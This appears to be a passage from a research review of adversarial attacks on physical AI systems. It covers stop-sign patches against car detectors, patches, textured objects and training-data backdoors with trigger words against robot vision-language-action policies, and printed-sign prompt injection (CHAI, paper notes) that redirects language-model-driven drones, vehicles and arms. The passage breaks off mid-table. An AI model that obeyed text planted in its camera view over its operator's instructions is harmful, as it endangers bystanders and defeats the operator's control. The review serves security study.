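The effect of this memory can be calculated. Suppose a car can recognise a sign from distance *d*, travels at speed *v* and needs a time *t* to recognise and store the sign. The approach then contains *m* = *d*/(*vt*) chances to store it. Let *f*ⱼ be the attack's success rate during chance *j*, which Wang and colleagues estimate from the share of fooled frames. An attacker hiding a real sign has to succeed every time, so the system-level rate is a product:

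SysHA = *f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*ₘ

An attacker creating a false sign has to succeed only once. The chance of this is 1 minus the chance of failing every time:

SysAA = 1 − (1 − *f*₁) × (1 − *f*₂) × … × (1 − *f*ₘ)

Testers usually measure the success rate over *n* equal ranges of distance, where *n* need not equal the number of chances, *m*. Each range covers *m*/*n* chances, so its factor in the product is raised to the power *m*/*n*.

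With a 50% success rate in each of five chances, hiding a sign succeeds about 3% of the time (0.5⁵), and creating a false one succeeds about 97% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵). A tester who averaged the frames would report 50% for both attacks.

Wang and colleagues applied the formulas to real attacks by printing the altered stop signs and filming them outdoors from up to 30 metres away. They ran academic detectors on the video and averaged the results over speeds from 40 to 56 km/h and storage times from 0.05 to 1 second. The table compares the frames in which each attack hid the sign with the estimated share of approaches in which the sign would stay hidden throughout. "Known model" means a white-box attack, and "other models" gives the average of transfer attacks on six detectors.

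| Hiding attack | Known model: frames | Known model: whole approach | Other models: frames | Other models: whole approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

A low success rate at even one distance greatly reduces the product. Against the known model, RP₂ worked in only 10.0% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, and FTE in only 3.1% between 15 and 20 metres. SIB worked in at least 56.6% of frames at every distance, so it keeps about half of its frame-level rate.

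Including memory raises the estimates for false signs instead. SIB's creators also designed a false stop sign, and against a known model the hiding attack fooled about three times as many frames as the false sign did. With memory included, the false sign succeeds in an estimated 87.6% of approaches and the hiding attack in 45.1%. Against the six other detectors, the estimates are 64.2% and 12.4%. Memory also leaves little benefit from some improvements to false signs. Nesting one pattern inside another, to cover short and long distances, raised the average frame-level success rate of an RP₂ false sign by 22%, but the estimated system-level rate only rose from 98.2% to 100%.

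### What if the chances are not independent?

Multiplying the rates is correct only if the chances are independent, meaning that success at 30 metres doesn't change the chance of success at 20. They probably aren't, because the camera records the same patch in the same light throughout an approach. At the opposite extreme, a single factor such as cloud cover could determine whether the attack succeeds throughout the approach. With a 50% success rate, hiding a sign and creating one would then each succeed half the time, and memory would make no difference.

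A case in between is more realistic. Suppose the attacker succeeds at 90% of chances on half of all days, when the light is favourable, and at 10% on the other half, so the average is still 50%. Over five chances, hiding succeeds (0.9⁵ + 0.1⁵)/2 of the time, or about 30%, and a false sign appears about 70% of the time. The difference shrinks from 94 percentage points to 41, but the false sign is still more likely to succeed.

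Even if an attack's successes at different distances are not independent, it cannot hide a sign more often than it succeeds at its worst distance, or make a false sign appear less often than it succeeds at its best. RP₂ and FTE would therefore still do badly at hiding a sign, because each rarely works at some distance. The estimate for SIB is less certain and could be closer to 57% than 45% if its successes occur together.

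The commercial tests also point to strong dependence, because every combination gave the same result in all three runs. The outcome seems to have depended more on lasting factors, such as the pattern and the car's model, than on independent chance events during each run.

The formula for hiding can also understate the danger of an attack when a car brakes for signs by itself. It counts the attack as a failure if the car stores the sign at any point before passing it, even in the last few metres. At 40 km/h, with the reaction time and braking assumed earlier, a car needs about 14 metres to stop. If it first detected a stop sign at 8 metres, it would show the sign on the dashboard but could not stop before the line.

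Neither formula covers an attack that makes the car read one sign as another, such as a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Wang and colleagues point out that the result then depends on whether a later reading replaces the stored one. If the car keeps its first reading, the attack must succeed when the car first recognises the sign. If later readings replace it, the last reading before a speed limit sign determines the result.

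### When other parts of the software overrule the model

Software can use fixed rules, as well as memory, to limit the effect of a wrong output. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) tested such rules in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They attacked three complete driving programs, called agents, that other researchers had submitted to a public competition. The attacker knew the parameters of the model that processes camera images but not the rest of the agent, and could not alter GPS readings.

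Two of the agents, TCP and NEAT, predict waypoints, a series of positions the car should pass through. A PID controller turns these into steering and throttle commands, computing each correction from the current error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing. Both agents also have a GPS-based rule to ignore the waypoints and steer towards the next position on the planned route if the waypoints point too far away from it. In the third agent, Rails, the model outputs the control commands directly.

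Wong and colleagues optimised a patch on the road surface to stop a simulated car by making the model brake or, for agents that use waypoints, place all the waypoints close to the car. The attack worked on all three agents, and none completed its route. The researchers repeated the test three times on TCP, one of the three agents, with the same result. A patch of random noise did not stop the car on TCP, and neither did an optimised patch prepared without correcting for the simulator's lighting and camera resolution.

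Steering attacks were harder. The researchers tried to make cars driven by TCP and NEAT enter the oncoming lane on a straight road or go past a right-hand turn. The patches changed the direction of the predicted waypoints, but the cars stayed in their lanes. When the researchers turned off TCP's rules, the same attack made the car leave its lane. NEAT still followed the turn without its rules, probably because of its PID controller. In another test, the researchers replaced the model's predicted direction with a constant left turn, and the rules still kept the car in its lane.

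The GPS rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town, but many other locations would need some other protection. The rule also depends on a correct GPS position, and Shen and colleagues list false satellite signals as a known way to attack vehicles. The rule does not prevent false stops, because the planned route gives the direction of travel but not whether the road ahead is clear.

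The study covers two locations and agents published in 2021 and 2022. As far as the researchers know, none of these agents controls real vehicles. The researchers also turned off lighting effects on the patches, which would otherwise have faded in the simulator's daylight, and real patches would not have that help. The steering results are still informative because, with the same patch and model, TCP behaved differently depending on a few lines of ordinary code.

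### Attacks designed for the whole car

The attackers described so far optimised their patches against a model and hoped that fooling it would also change how the car drove. Before Ningfei Wang led the commercial tests, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) examined in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* what happens when an attacker plans for braking and tracking from the start. They began with five pairings of published stop sign attacks and detectors, filmed printed signs at distances from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often each detector found them. They then fed these detection rates into a simulated car with tracking, planning and control software.

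None of the five attacks made the car cross the stop line at 40, 48 or 56 km/h, although the most effective had fooled its detector in 71.2% of frames. The car was always tracking the stop sign before it reached its braking distance. Under the SIB attack, for example, YOLOv3 still detected the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres away, and a car travelling at 48 km/h needs about 15 metres to brake.

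The 71.2% for RP₂ was misleading even as a share of frames. YOLOv2, the detector it targeted, also missed the unaltered stop sign beyond 20 metres, so the attack's near-perfect success rate at those distances did not depend on the stickers. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the unaltered one. An attack's success rate needs to be compared with how often the detector misses the same sign at the same distance without the attack.

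Wang and colleagues then developed SysAdv, which changes how often an attacker uses each simulated sign size when optimising a patch. Earlier attackers had used all sizes equally often. But a sign's width in the image is proportional to 1/*D*, where *D* is its distance, so it stays small for most of the approach and grows quickly at the end. At constant speed, the time the car spends near a given width *s* is proportional to 1/*s*². SysAdv chooses sizes in the same proportion, using widths near 50 pixels four times as often as widths near 100.

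SysAdv also leaves out distances that cannot affect the result. Beyond the detector's range there is no detection to prevent, and within the braking distance the car can no longer stop in time. This makes the search easier because one pattern does not have to work at every apparent size. The table shows how often the simulated car crossed the stop line in ten runs at each speed. The researchers left out speeds where it crossed the line even without an attack.

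| Attack and detector | Speed | Original attack | Redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂ on YOLOv2 | 40 km/h | 0% | 100% |
| FTE on YOLOv3 | 40 km/h | 0% | 40% |
| FTE on YOLOv3 | 48 km/h | 0% | 100% |
| FTE on YOLOv5 | 40 km/h | 0% | 10% |
| FTE on YOLOv5 | 48 km/h | 0% | 80% |
| FTE on YOLOv5 | 56 km/h | 0% | 100% |

The average increase is about 70 percentage points. Choosing realistic sizes alone gave about 20 points and restricting the distances alone gave about 28, so most of the effect required both. The 10% result also required smoothing the pattern.

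The attacks on YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 worked better at higher speeds because the car needs more distance to brake, so it has to recognise the sign from farther away, where it looks smaller. Gentle braking has the same effect. With one common tracker setting, the original FTE attack on YOLOv5 at 56 km/h caused no violations when the car braked at 6 m/s², which takes about 20 metres, but caused them in 20% of runs at 3.4 m/s², which takes about 36 metres. Beyond 30 metres, the original attack hid the sign in at least 96% of frames.

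Some older attacks were dangerous without any redesign. Wang and colleagues also tested a T-shirt pattern meant to hide pedestrians, which they inserted digitally into real videos. The original pattern led to a collision in an average of 47% of simulated runs, and the redesigned one in 82%. The failure of the stop sign attacks therefore does not generalise to every object a car has to detect.

The simulation may have underestimated the original attacks. In each frame, the software randomly decided whether to drop the detection, using the rate measured for that distance. Real misses probably come in clusters, because successive frames are nearly identical, and a cluster of misses makes a tracker delete an object. On the other hand, all the attacks were white-box, and the simulated car had no LiDAR to check its camera. The later commercial tests did not include SysAdv, because they covered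 only attacks already shown to transfer to unknown models, so they do not show how a commercial car would respond to a patch designed around its braking distance.

### Which rates are too high and which too low

Frame-level success rates usually far overstate how often an attacker could hide a sign from an unfamiliar car. The commercial tests, the simulations and the calculation with memory all support this, and each has different weaknesses. The rates are less informative about an attacker who knows the model and plans for the car's braking and tracking. Such attackers are probably rare, but a manufacturer cannot use the 28 failed combinations to rule them out.

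The same rates can be too low for false signs. A false stop sign that fools the camera for a second may stay in memory until the car has passed it. Two production cars displayed Ma and colleagues' false signs in 97% of runs, which is consistent with this explanation. Wang and colleagues attacked only real signs in their commercial study, so their figures for false signs are estimates. Memory also makes false signs harder to defend against than hiding attacks, because a defence has to reveal a hidden sign only once but has to stop a false one every time the car could store it.

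End-to-end models could remove some of this protection, since they leave fewer places for fixed rules and may have no separate tracker or stored list of signs. TCP, for example, left its lane with its rules turned off. But those rules also show that engineers can check a model's output from outside, whatever happens inside it. Wong and colleagues did not try steering attacks on Rails, which raises the most concern because its model outputs commands directly. For a commercial car, testers need to know whether anything independent of the network can overrule its steering. They can find out by comparing the network's output with the command that reaches the wheels, but this usually requires the manufacturer's help.

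## How easily are learned robot policies misled by what their cameras see?

Researchers increasingly use a single model to control a robot arm, much as the Rails driving agent uses one to drive. This vision-language-action model (VLA) is the arm's policy, the program that chooses its next movement. Developers train VLAs largely on recordings of tasks that people performed by remote control.

### From an image to a movement

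A VLA first converts each small region of the image, and each word of the instruction, into a list of numbers. A large neural network, usually adapted from a language model, combines these lists and computes the next action. For an arm with a gripper, an action typically consists of seven numbers:

*a* = [Δ*x*, Δ*y*, Δ*z*, Δ*α*, Δ*β*, Δ*γ*, *g*]

The first three move the gripper, the next three turn it, and *g* opens or closes it.

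Models generate these numbers in two main ways. OpenVLA, an open-source model that many attack studies use, divides the range of each number into 256 steps and picks one, as a language model picks the next word. If the range for Δ*x* is 4 cm, each step is about 0.16 mm. The model π0 instead starts with random numbers and refines them over several rounds into a continuous trajectory, much as an image generator turns noise into a picture. Many models output several actions at once, and the arm carries out some or all of them before the model receives new images.

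The feedback from these images decides what becomes of a small error. In a simplified model, the gripper's position error *e* changes with each new image as follows:

*e*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − *k*) · *e*ₜ + *b*

Here *b* is the error an attack adds at each step and *k* is the share of the existing error that the policy corrects. If *b* is 1 mm and the policy corrects nothing, the gripper is 5 cm off after 50 steps and misses a cup. If the policy corrects a fifth of the error at each step, the error never exceeds 5 mm, and the grasp may still succeed. But the correction relies on the same camera images that the attack alters. A patch that shifts the cup's apparent position makes the policy steer towards the wrong place, so *k* can shrink or become negative. Once the arm has drifted far from its usual path, the camera images also differ from those in the training recordings, which makes further errors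 more likely. Some failures, such as knocking the cup off the table, can't be corrected afterwards.

The loop complicates the attacker's work too, because the images change once the arm leaves its normal path, just as they do when a car drifts out of its lane. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) addresses this problem with patches computed from only the first few frames of a run.

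### Failing, freezing and following the attacker

An attacker's easiest goal is to make a task fail, because almost any sufficiently large deviation will do. Freezing an arm is harder, since the attacker has to make the policy output "no movement" repeatedly. Making the robot carry out a chosen sequence, such as picking up a particular object and putting it in a bin, is harder still, because one bad grasp ruins it. If each of 50 actions independently had a 98% chance of being correct, the whole sequence would succeed in only 36% of attempts.

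Ranking these attacks by possible harm gives a different order. A failed task may mean only a missed cup, though a flailing arm can also hit someone. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, describes freezing as "total operational paralysis", in which the model ignores later instructions. Freezing can be dangerous even for an arm, which can injure someone if it stops while pressing on them or holding something hot. An attacker who imposes a sequence of actions can choose the harm.

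Li, Zhao and colleagues compared attacks with all three goals in *AttackVLA* (2025). They ran nine attacks on the models OpenVLA, SpatialVLA and π0-fast, a version of π0 that outputs actions as tokens. The tasks came from LIBERO, a simulator with written instructions such as "pick up the orange juice and place it in the basket". It has four groups of ten tasks, covering spatial relations, objects, goals and longer jobs with several steps. The table gives average success rates for seven of the attacks, the last three of which are backdoors.

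| Attack | What the attacker changes | What counts as success | OpenVLA | SpatialVLA | π0-fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UADA | Patch in the image | Task fails | 100% | 39.5% | Not tested |
| TMA | Patch in the image | Task fails | 100% | 54.7% | 24.8% |
| FreezeVLA | Camera image | Arm stays still | 95.4% | 73.3% | 59.8% |
| RoboGCG | Instruction | Arm stays still | 79.1% | 6.9% | 0% |
| BadVLA | Training data; a red mug as trigger | Task fails | 98.1% | 98.3% | 98.7% |
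| TabVLA | Training data; a red dot as trigger | Arm stays still | 97.0% | 73.8% | 94.0% |
| BackdoorVLA | Training data; an object and a word as triggers | Arm performs the chosen sequence | 75.4% | 51.6% | 48.2% |

When an attacker has no access to training, results on OpenVLA are a poor guide to other models. Patches that stopped OpenVLA from completing any task left π0-fast working most of the time. Li and colleagues attribute OpenVLA's weakness to the simple way it divides actions into steps, but SpatialVLA also divides them into steps and held up much better, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

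Rates for "task fails" also include failures the attack did not cause. Versions of SpatialVLA with a backdoor failed in about 40% of simulated runs with no trigger present. If the unmodified model does no better, the patch may have caused almost none of the failures in UADA's 39.5% rate. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem for the backdoors that disrupt tasks. The problem hardly affects BackdoorVLA, because an arm is unlikely to perform the attacker's whole sequence by accident.

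BackdoorVLA uses two triggers, an object in the scene and a word in the instruction. On average, the attack succeeded in 66.7% of trials with the word alone, 46.2% with the object alone and 58.4% with both. With only the object, π0-fast performed the attacker's chosen actions in just 2.2% of trials in the goal group of tasks, so a backdoor that works well in one set of tasks can be almost useless in another.

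### What survived on a real arm

Li and colleagues then tried three of the attacks on a Franka Emika arm, a common research robot with seven joints, controlled by π0-fast. For TMA, they printed the patch from the simulation and placed it in the scene. For the backdoors, they used a blue cube as the visible trigger. BackdoorVLA also needed the word "magic" in the instruction, and was meant to make the arm either put a piece of fried chicken on a plate or throw it in a rubbish bin.

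TabVLA's success rate fell from 94% in simulation to 20% on a physical robot. The printed TMA patch made tasks fail in 42.5% of trials, compared with 24.8% in simulation, but this comparison is misleading. In the BackdoorVLA trials, the arm completed only 60% of its tasks even without a trigger. If the model in the TMA trials was equally unreliable, about 40% of its runs would have failed without any patch, and the patch would have added very few failures.

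BackdoorVLA made the arm perform the chosen sequence in 50% of trials. This is the strongest hardware result in the study, given that the same arm completed ordinary tasks only 60% of the time. It also assumes the strongest attacker, one who had poisoned 4% of the training data. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes an attack intended to work without access to the training data. It uses a natural-looking patch meant to drive the policy towards a chosen action whenever the patch is visible, and one variant needs only the actions the model outputs. However, a single repeated action, such as a push to the left, is easier to impose than a grasp followed by a delivery.

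### A textured ball on the table

An attacker can also bring an object into the workspace. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026), Yang, Liu and colleagues computed a texture for a ball 6 cm across and placed it at random within view of the cameras. They attacked π0 and RDT, which also refines random numbers into trajectories, on 13 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot.

The search minimised a weighted sum of four terms: task failure (0.45), distance from the normal path (0.30), abrupt changes of direction (0.20), and a smooth, printable texture (0.05). Errors late in a task counted for more because the gripper has to be precise then. Since the researchers did not use the models' internal calculations, they randomly changed every pixel slightly up or down, ran the task with that change and with its exact opposite, and adjusted the texture in whichever direction worked better. Each step takes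 two runs, regardless of the number of pixels. This counts as a black-box attack, but it took about a week of computing, and the attacker must be able to run the target model repeatedly in a simulator.

The paper's main finding is that the ball reduces average success rates by 31.2 to 39.9 percentage points. The next table gives averages calculated from the results for the individual tasks, because the averages printed in the paper don't quite match those results. The cluttered scenes had random lighting, materials and irrelevant objects.

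| Model and scene | Success without ball | Success with ball | Drop in percentage points | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDT, tidy | 59.5% | 27.2% | 32.3 | 54% |
| RDT, cluttered | 33.2% | 2.0% | 31.2 | 94% |
| π0, tidy | 76.7% | 36.8% | 39.9 | 52% |
| π0, cluttered | 35.7% | 1.8% | 33.8 | 95% |

The ball therefore did more damage than the headline suggests, especially in cluttered scenes, where hardly any task succeeded. However, both models already failed about two thirds of the time in those scenes without the ball.

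On a real two-armed robot, average success over five tasks fell from 43.2% to 17.6% for RDT and from 60.2% to 28.4% for π0. These drops of 25.6 and 31.8 percentage points are about 82% as large as those in simulation. One passage of the paper wrongly presents 82% as the relative fall in the success rate, which was 59% for RDT and 53% for π0.

The researchers did not test a plain ball of the same size. An unfamiliar object on the table may confuse a policy whatever its colour, or get in the way of the arm. The texture must contribute something, since removing the task-failure goal from the search reduced the drop for RDT in tidy scenes from 32.3 to 18.6 points, but the paper does not show how much of the drop would remain with no texture at all. The researchers also tested the ball on the same two models they had used in the search, so "universal" does not mean that it would work on a policy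 not used in the search.

### One patch, five policies

In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested both points in simulation. They optimised a patch on FastWAM and used it unchanged against four other policies. FastWAM, LaWAM and Cosmos Policy are world action models, which build on predictions of how a scene will change. π0 and OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, are VLAs.

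The researchers designed the patch to change FastWAM's internal numbers as much as possible just before the model converts them into actions, without specifying a wrong movement. The patch was a square 25 cm wide and lay beneath an object the robot had to pick up. As a control, they put a random pattern of the same size in the same place. The table gives task success over 400 runs per condition for the version of the patch designed to maximise the difference in direction between the vectors of internal numbers with and without the patch.

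| Policy | No patch | Random pattern | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM (used to make the patch) | 95.5% | 62.3% | 32.5% |
| LaWAM | 99.0% | 92.3% | 36.8% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86.0% | 38.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.3% | 87.5% | 50.0% |
| π0 | 93.0% | 76.3% | 26.0% |

The patch transferred well between policies, which is more worrying for defenders than most of the transfer results for road signs. An attacker who can download one robot policy may be able to disrupt another without testing the patch on it. However, the random pattern alone produced more than half of the performance drop on FastWAM, compared with only about a tenth on LaWAM. A study without this control could mistake a policy's poor performance with unfamiliar tablecloths for the effect of an attack.

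The patch's placement mattered as much as its pattern. OpenVLA-OFT had success rates between 78% and 87% when the same patch was at three fixed spots on the table, away from any particular object. That is close to the 87.5% for a random pattern under the object. The attacker therefore needs access to the right part of the table, and a 25 cm square under a bowl is easy to notice.

Moving the patch also changed which part of a job failed. In six tasks with two objects, the researchers put the patch beneath the second object. Only 7 of 300 runs succeeded, and in 265 of the 293 failures the robot had dealt with the first object correctly. An attacker therefore has some choice over which step fails, but not over how the robot moves. The researchers also report that printed patches disrupted a real robot, but the main paper gives no success rates for those trials.

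### How much goes wrong without an attacker

If random patterns cause failures, ordinary changes in a workshop may too. In *Eva-VLA* (2025), Liu, Ruan and colleagues kept the camera's viewpoint fixed while they turned objects to different angles, moved a light and placed everyday pictures such as barcodes on the simulated tabletop. They compared random changes with the worst ones found by a search that tried ten settings per round for up to 50 rounds. The table gives average failure rates, with the worst case after the slash.

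| Model | No change | Objects turned: random / worst | Lighting: random / worst | Picture on table: random / worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 23.5% | 56% / 83% | 38% / 63% | 33% / 71% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 42% / 68% | 26% / 48% | 21% / 56% |
| UniVLA | 7.3% | 49.5% / 88% | 12.5% / 34.5% | 14.3% / 63.8% |
| π0.5 | 4.0% | 35% / 86% | 5% / 12% | 12% / 46% |

Random changes alone made OpenVLA-OFT fail four to nine times as often, so an attacker who only wants this policy to fail could start with a simple change such as moving a lamp. Not all VLAs share this weakness to lighting. Random lighting barely affected π0.5, a successor to π0, and it failed in only 12% of runs under the worst lighting found. Every model still had trouble with rotated objects. Some of those failures may not be caused by what the camera sees, because the changes included knocked-over cups, which are also harder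 to grasp.

Deliberately chosen arrangements can cause many more failures than random ones. With pictures on the table, π0.5 failed in 12% of runs at random positions and in 46% at the positions the search found. The most harmful arrangements can be quite specific. In the spatial tasks, the worst object angles caused π0.5 to fail 98% of the time, but the rate fell to 18% when the researchers spread their choices ten times as widely around those angles. A factory might run for months without such an arrangement occurring by chance, but an attacker with a copy of the model could search for one.

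With the worst object angles, OpenVLA failed 98% of the long tasks, up from 46.3% without any change, and 71% of the spatial ones, up from 15.3%. Liu, Ruan and colleagues also conclude from the 98% and 71% failure rates that effects compound severely over longer tasks. But the increase was about 52 points for the long tasks and 56 for the spatial ones, so these figures don't demonstrate compounding, although a rate near 100% leaves little room to measure it.

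Simple image noise can also disrupt a policy as much as an optimised patch. In *When Alignment Fails*, Yan, Xie and colleagues (2025) attacked OpenVLA in LIBERO with altered images, altered instructions and both together. Scattered black and white pixels made 84.9% of runs fail, compared with about 75% for an optimised patch designed to resemble an object in the scene. A patch on the robot's arm made every run fail, probably because it stays in view wherever the arm goes. Changing "the black bowl" in the instruction to "the one" could make the arm grasp the wrong object.

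Their combined attack changed both the image and the instruction to disrupt how the model matches words to image regions. It altered as much as possible the similarity between the model's internal representations of each word and each region, which is normally high for the word "bowl" and the region that shows the bowl. Average failure rates under this attack were between 95.6% and 100%. The researchers tested only one model, with five trials per task, and did not report a failure rate for unaltered inputs, so it is uncertain how many of the failures each attack caused.

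### A failed task and an injured person

All these rates treat a task as either completed or failed. An arm that drops a cup, an arm that strikes a person and an arm that never moves all count as failures. If the robot delivers the cup but knocks a bottle of solvent off the table on the way, the task still counts as a success.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RedVLA*, counted unsafe events separately from task success. They added a hazard to the simulated scene, such as an object in the gripper's path, without tampering with the camera image or the instruction. If the robot avoided the hazard, a program moved it towards the nearest point on the gripper's path and tried again, up to ten times. Across six models, this produced the intended unsafe event in 64.9% to 95.5% of runs. OpenVLA had the lowest rate, perhaps because it was the least capable and often did not get far enough to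 do harm.

In most unsafe runs, the robot was completing its task or at least handling the right objects. Counting failed tasks would therefore miss some unsafe runs and misjudge the danger of the others. The rates do not measure how often accidents would happen by chance, because the program kept moving the hazard until the arm reached it. The unsafe events were damage to goods, misuse of dangerous items, damage to the robot and harm to the surroundings, and did not include injury to a person.

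The attack studies do not measure injury either. Yang and colleagues found that the gripper strayed by an average of 19% to 27% of the straight-line distance between the start and end of its normal path. For a 40 cm movement that is 8 to 11 cm, enough to matter if a hand is nearby. But RDT and π0 start each trajectory from random numbers, so undisturbed runs can also differ, and Yang and colleagues do not say by how much. During the Franka trials, a patch made the arm crash into the rubbish bin. This is more alarming than a missed grasp, but both count as one failure each. Liu, Ruan and colleagues saw jerky, oscillating movements on a real arm and call them a significant risk to people, but they do not report speeds or contact forces.

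To judge the danger, testers would need to record the arm's speed, force and distance from people with the robot's own limits switched on. The conventional controller that drives the joints can cap speed and force whatever the camera shows. Such a cap may make a violent error harmless, but it does not stop an arm from gently placing the wrong chemical in a container.

### Laboratory arms and industrial robots

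The hardware experiments used research robot arms, small sets of tabletop tasks and policies that often failed without any attack. No factory would accept a robot that completes 60% of its jobs, so a policy in commercial use would presumably be more reliable, and perhaps also harder to disrupt. But it might be reliable only because its scene never changes, and a new object on the table could still disrupt it. These experiments can't show whether a more reliable policy would also be harder to disrupt.

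Yan and colleagues and Liu, Ruan and colleagues both describe recent deployments in manufacturing, but they cite research papers rather than working production lines. Many industrial arms repeat programmed movements, and a patch on the table cannot affect an arm without a camera. Others use a camera only to locate the next part, while ordinary software plans the path and rejects positions outside a permitted area. Attacks on VLAs are weak evidence of how vulnerable these machines are. They matter most to a company that plans to replace such a system with a learned policy, because its engineers would lose a fixed path or an explicit position that they could check.

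## Can text, speech or altered images redirect machines run by language models?

Some machines now use a general-purpose language model that accepts images as well as text and can read writing in those images. The model usually chooses what to do next, such as which roof a drone should land on, and other software works out the movements. If someone leaves a written instruction in front of the camera, the model may follow it instead of the operator's. This is prompt injection through the physical scene, and it differs from most of the attacks on robot policies described so far, which used patterns and objects that carry no message for a person.

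### Why a sign can act as an order

A conventional control program receives commands and measurements through separate channels. A faulty temperature sensor can report a false value, but the program does not execute that value as a command. A vision-language model has no such separation. Its output *y* is

*y* = *f*ₗ(*f*ᵥ(*I*), *f*ₜ(*p*))

Here *f*ᵥ converts the camera image *I* into lists of numbers, *f*ₜ does the same for the operator's instruction *p*, and the language model *f*ₗ processes both together. The words on a sign arrive as part of *I* and pass through the same network as the words in *p*, and nothing in the input reliably marks which words have authority. Developers can train a model to favour the operator's words, but it learns only a tendency to do so and may still follow the sign.

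Ignoring all text would protect a machine from signs meant to redirect it, but would also make it less useful. For example, a car at roadworks should stop when a worker holds up a stop board. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, mention online videos of autonomous vehicles struggling with signs of this kind.

The stickers on the stop sign worked because they made a classifier misread it. In a prompt injection, the model reads the sign correctly but wrongly obeys it, so a model that reads better can be easier to attack. Burbano and colleagues found that their signs carried over to new images better on GPT-4o than on the smaller open model InternVL, which they attribute to GPT-4o's better text recognition.

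### How CHAI finds a sign that works

Holding up a sign with an order on it often fails to redirect a machine run by a language model. In one driving scene, Burbano and colleagues showed a model the same wording in two colour schemes, and only one scheme changed its decision. Their method, CHAI, searches for wording and appearance together. It is a black-box attack, but it assumes that the attacker can query the model with images and knows the developer's written instructions to the model.

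The search has two stages. In the first, a second language model proposes short phrases. A program pastes each phrase into several images as a plain sign, records how often the target model gives the output the attacker wants, and returns the scores so that the next proposals improve. This produces a short list of phrases. In the second stage, an optimiser tries random combinations of phrase, letter colour and background colour, keeps the best ones, and draws the next batch mostly from similar combinations. It looks for the combination *π* that maximises the number of images *Iᵢ* for which

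*f*(*p*, *g*(*Iᵢ*, *π*)) = *y*′

where *g* pastes the sign into the image and *y*′ is the output the attacker wants. As with printed patches, optimising over many views helps the attack work on new ones. In the drone task, signs optimised for a single image succeeded in 84% of cases on the images they were made for but in 48% on new ones. A sign optimised for several images at once reached 71% on new ones.

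The researchers tested three tasks. In the first, a drone must choose between an empty roof and a crowded one for an emergency landing, and the attacker puts a sign on the crowded roof. In the second, a program called CloudTrack searches drone images for a particular police car, and the attacker labels a civilian car to match. In the third, the driving agent DriveLM sends a language model a series of questions about images from six cameras and then picks a manoeuvre. The attacker wants it to move off or turn while pedestrians are crossing. The table shows the share of new images in which each model produced the output the attacker wanted.

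| Task | GPT-4o: no sign | GPT-4o: with sign | InternVL: no sign | InternVL: with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Tracking | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |

InternVL often made the dangerous choice with no sign present. In the driving task, the sign raised the rate of dangerous choices by only about 18 percentage points, to 51.3%, so the result mostly reflects a model unfit for the job. GPT-4o's results are much stronger evidence that the attack works, since it almost never made these errors without a sign.

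On the images used in the search, GPT-4o's rates were 72.75% for landing, 92% for tracking and 81.8% for driving. The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* gives the same figure for driving but 68.1% for landing, probably from an earlier version of the paper.

Burbano and colleagues conclude that wording matters more than appearance. Their tracking results support this, since well-chosen words fooled GPT-4o in 86.5% of cases even in plain colours. In the landing task, however, the attack needed both good wording and optimised colours. It succeeded in 72.75% of cases with both, 25.5% with good words in plain colours, and 6.3% with poor words in optimised colours. The language of the sign made little difference. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also changed DriveLM's decision, so an attacker could pick a language that few passers-by understand.

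### One closed-loop test and a small vehicle

All the rates above come from single images. The researchers also ran the landing task as a closed loop in AirSim, a flight simulator. Without a sign, the drone always landed on the clear roof. With a sign on the other roof, which was strewn with debris, it landed there in 92% of runs. Every run used the same pair of roofs and the same flight path, so the increase from 72.75% for still images doesn't show that movement makes the attack more effective.

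A physical test used printed signs placed in front of a small robotic vehicle while a second vehicle blocked its way. The correct command was to stop. GPT-4o output the command to drive on in 4.3% of cases without a sign, 87.8% with the sign on the blocking vehicle and 92.5% with the sign beside it. The rates for InternVL were 17.4%, 54.3% and 42.1%, respectively. In one case, GPT-4o's answer mentioned the obstacle and the risk of a collision but still included the command to proceed because of the sign.

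Burbano and colleagues scored the commands that the models gave for photographs from the vehicle's camera, so the rates do not measure collisions, although the paper describes this as a closed-loop setting. A moving vehicle would query its model repeatedly, and a single command to stop might be enough to prevent a crash. At 87.8% per query, the attack would succeed five times in a row in about 52% of approaches if the queries were independent, and in up to 88% if the results were as closely linked as in the road sign tests. Attacking a drone that chooses its landing site only once is easier because the attack needs to succeed only once.

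### Which kinds of written note work?

An attacker may not need any optimisation. For *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) from the Singapore University of Technology and Design wrote 20 ordinary notes and laid them, one at a time, on a table with fruit, vegetables and three coloured baskets. They gave each model an overhead photograph and a command to put a fruit in the blue basket. The model answered with an object, a basket and a list of steps.

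The researchers tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-32B with three versions of the command and three table layouts. They ran each combination ten times, for a total of 5,670 trials, including controls with a friendly note. An attack succeeded if the model chose the object and basket the note was meant to make it choose. The friendly note never led to such a choice. The next table gives the success rates for each type of note, averaged over the three commands.

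| Type of note | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A label that names a place or basket | 0% | 0% | 0% |
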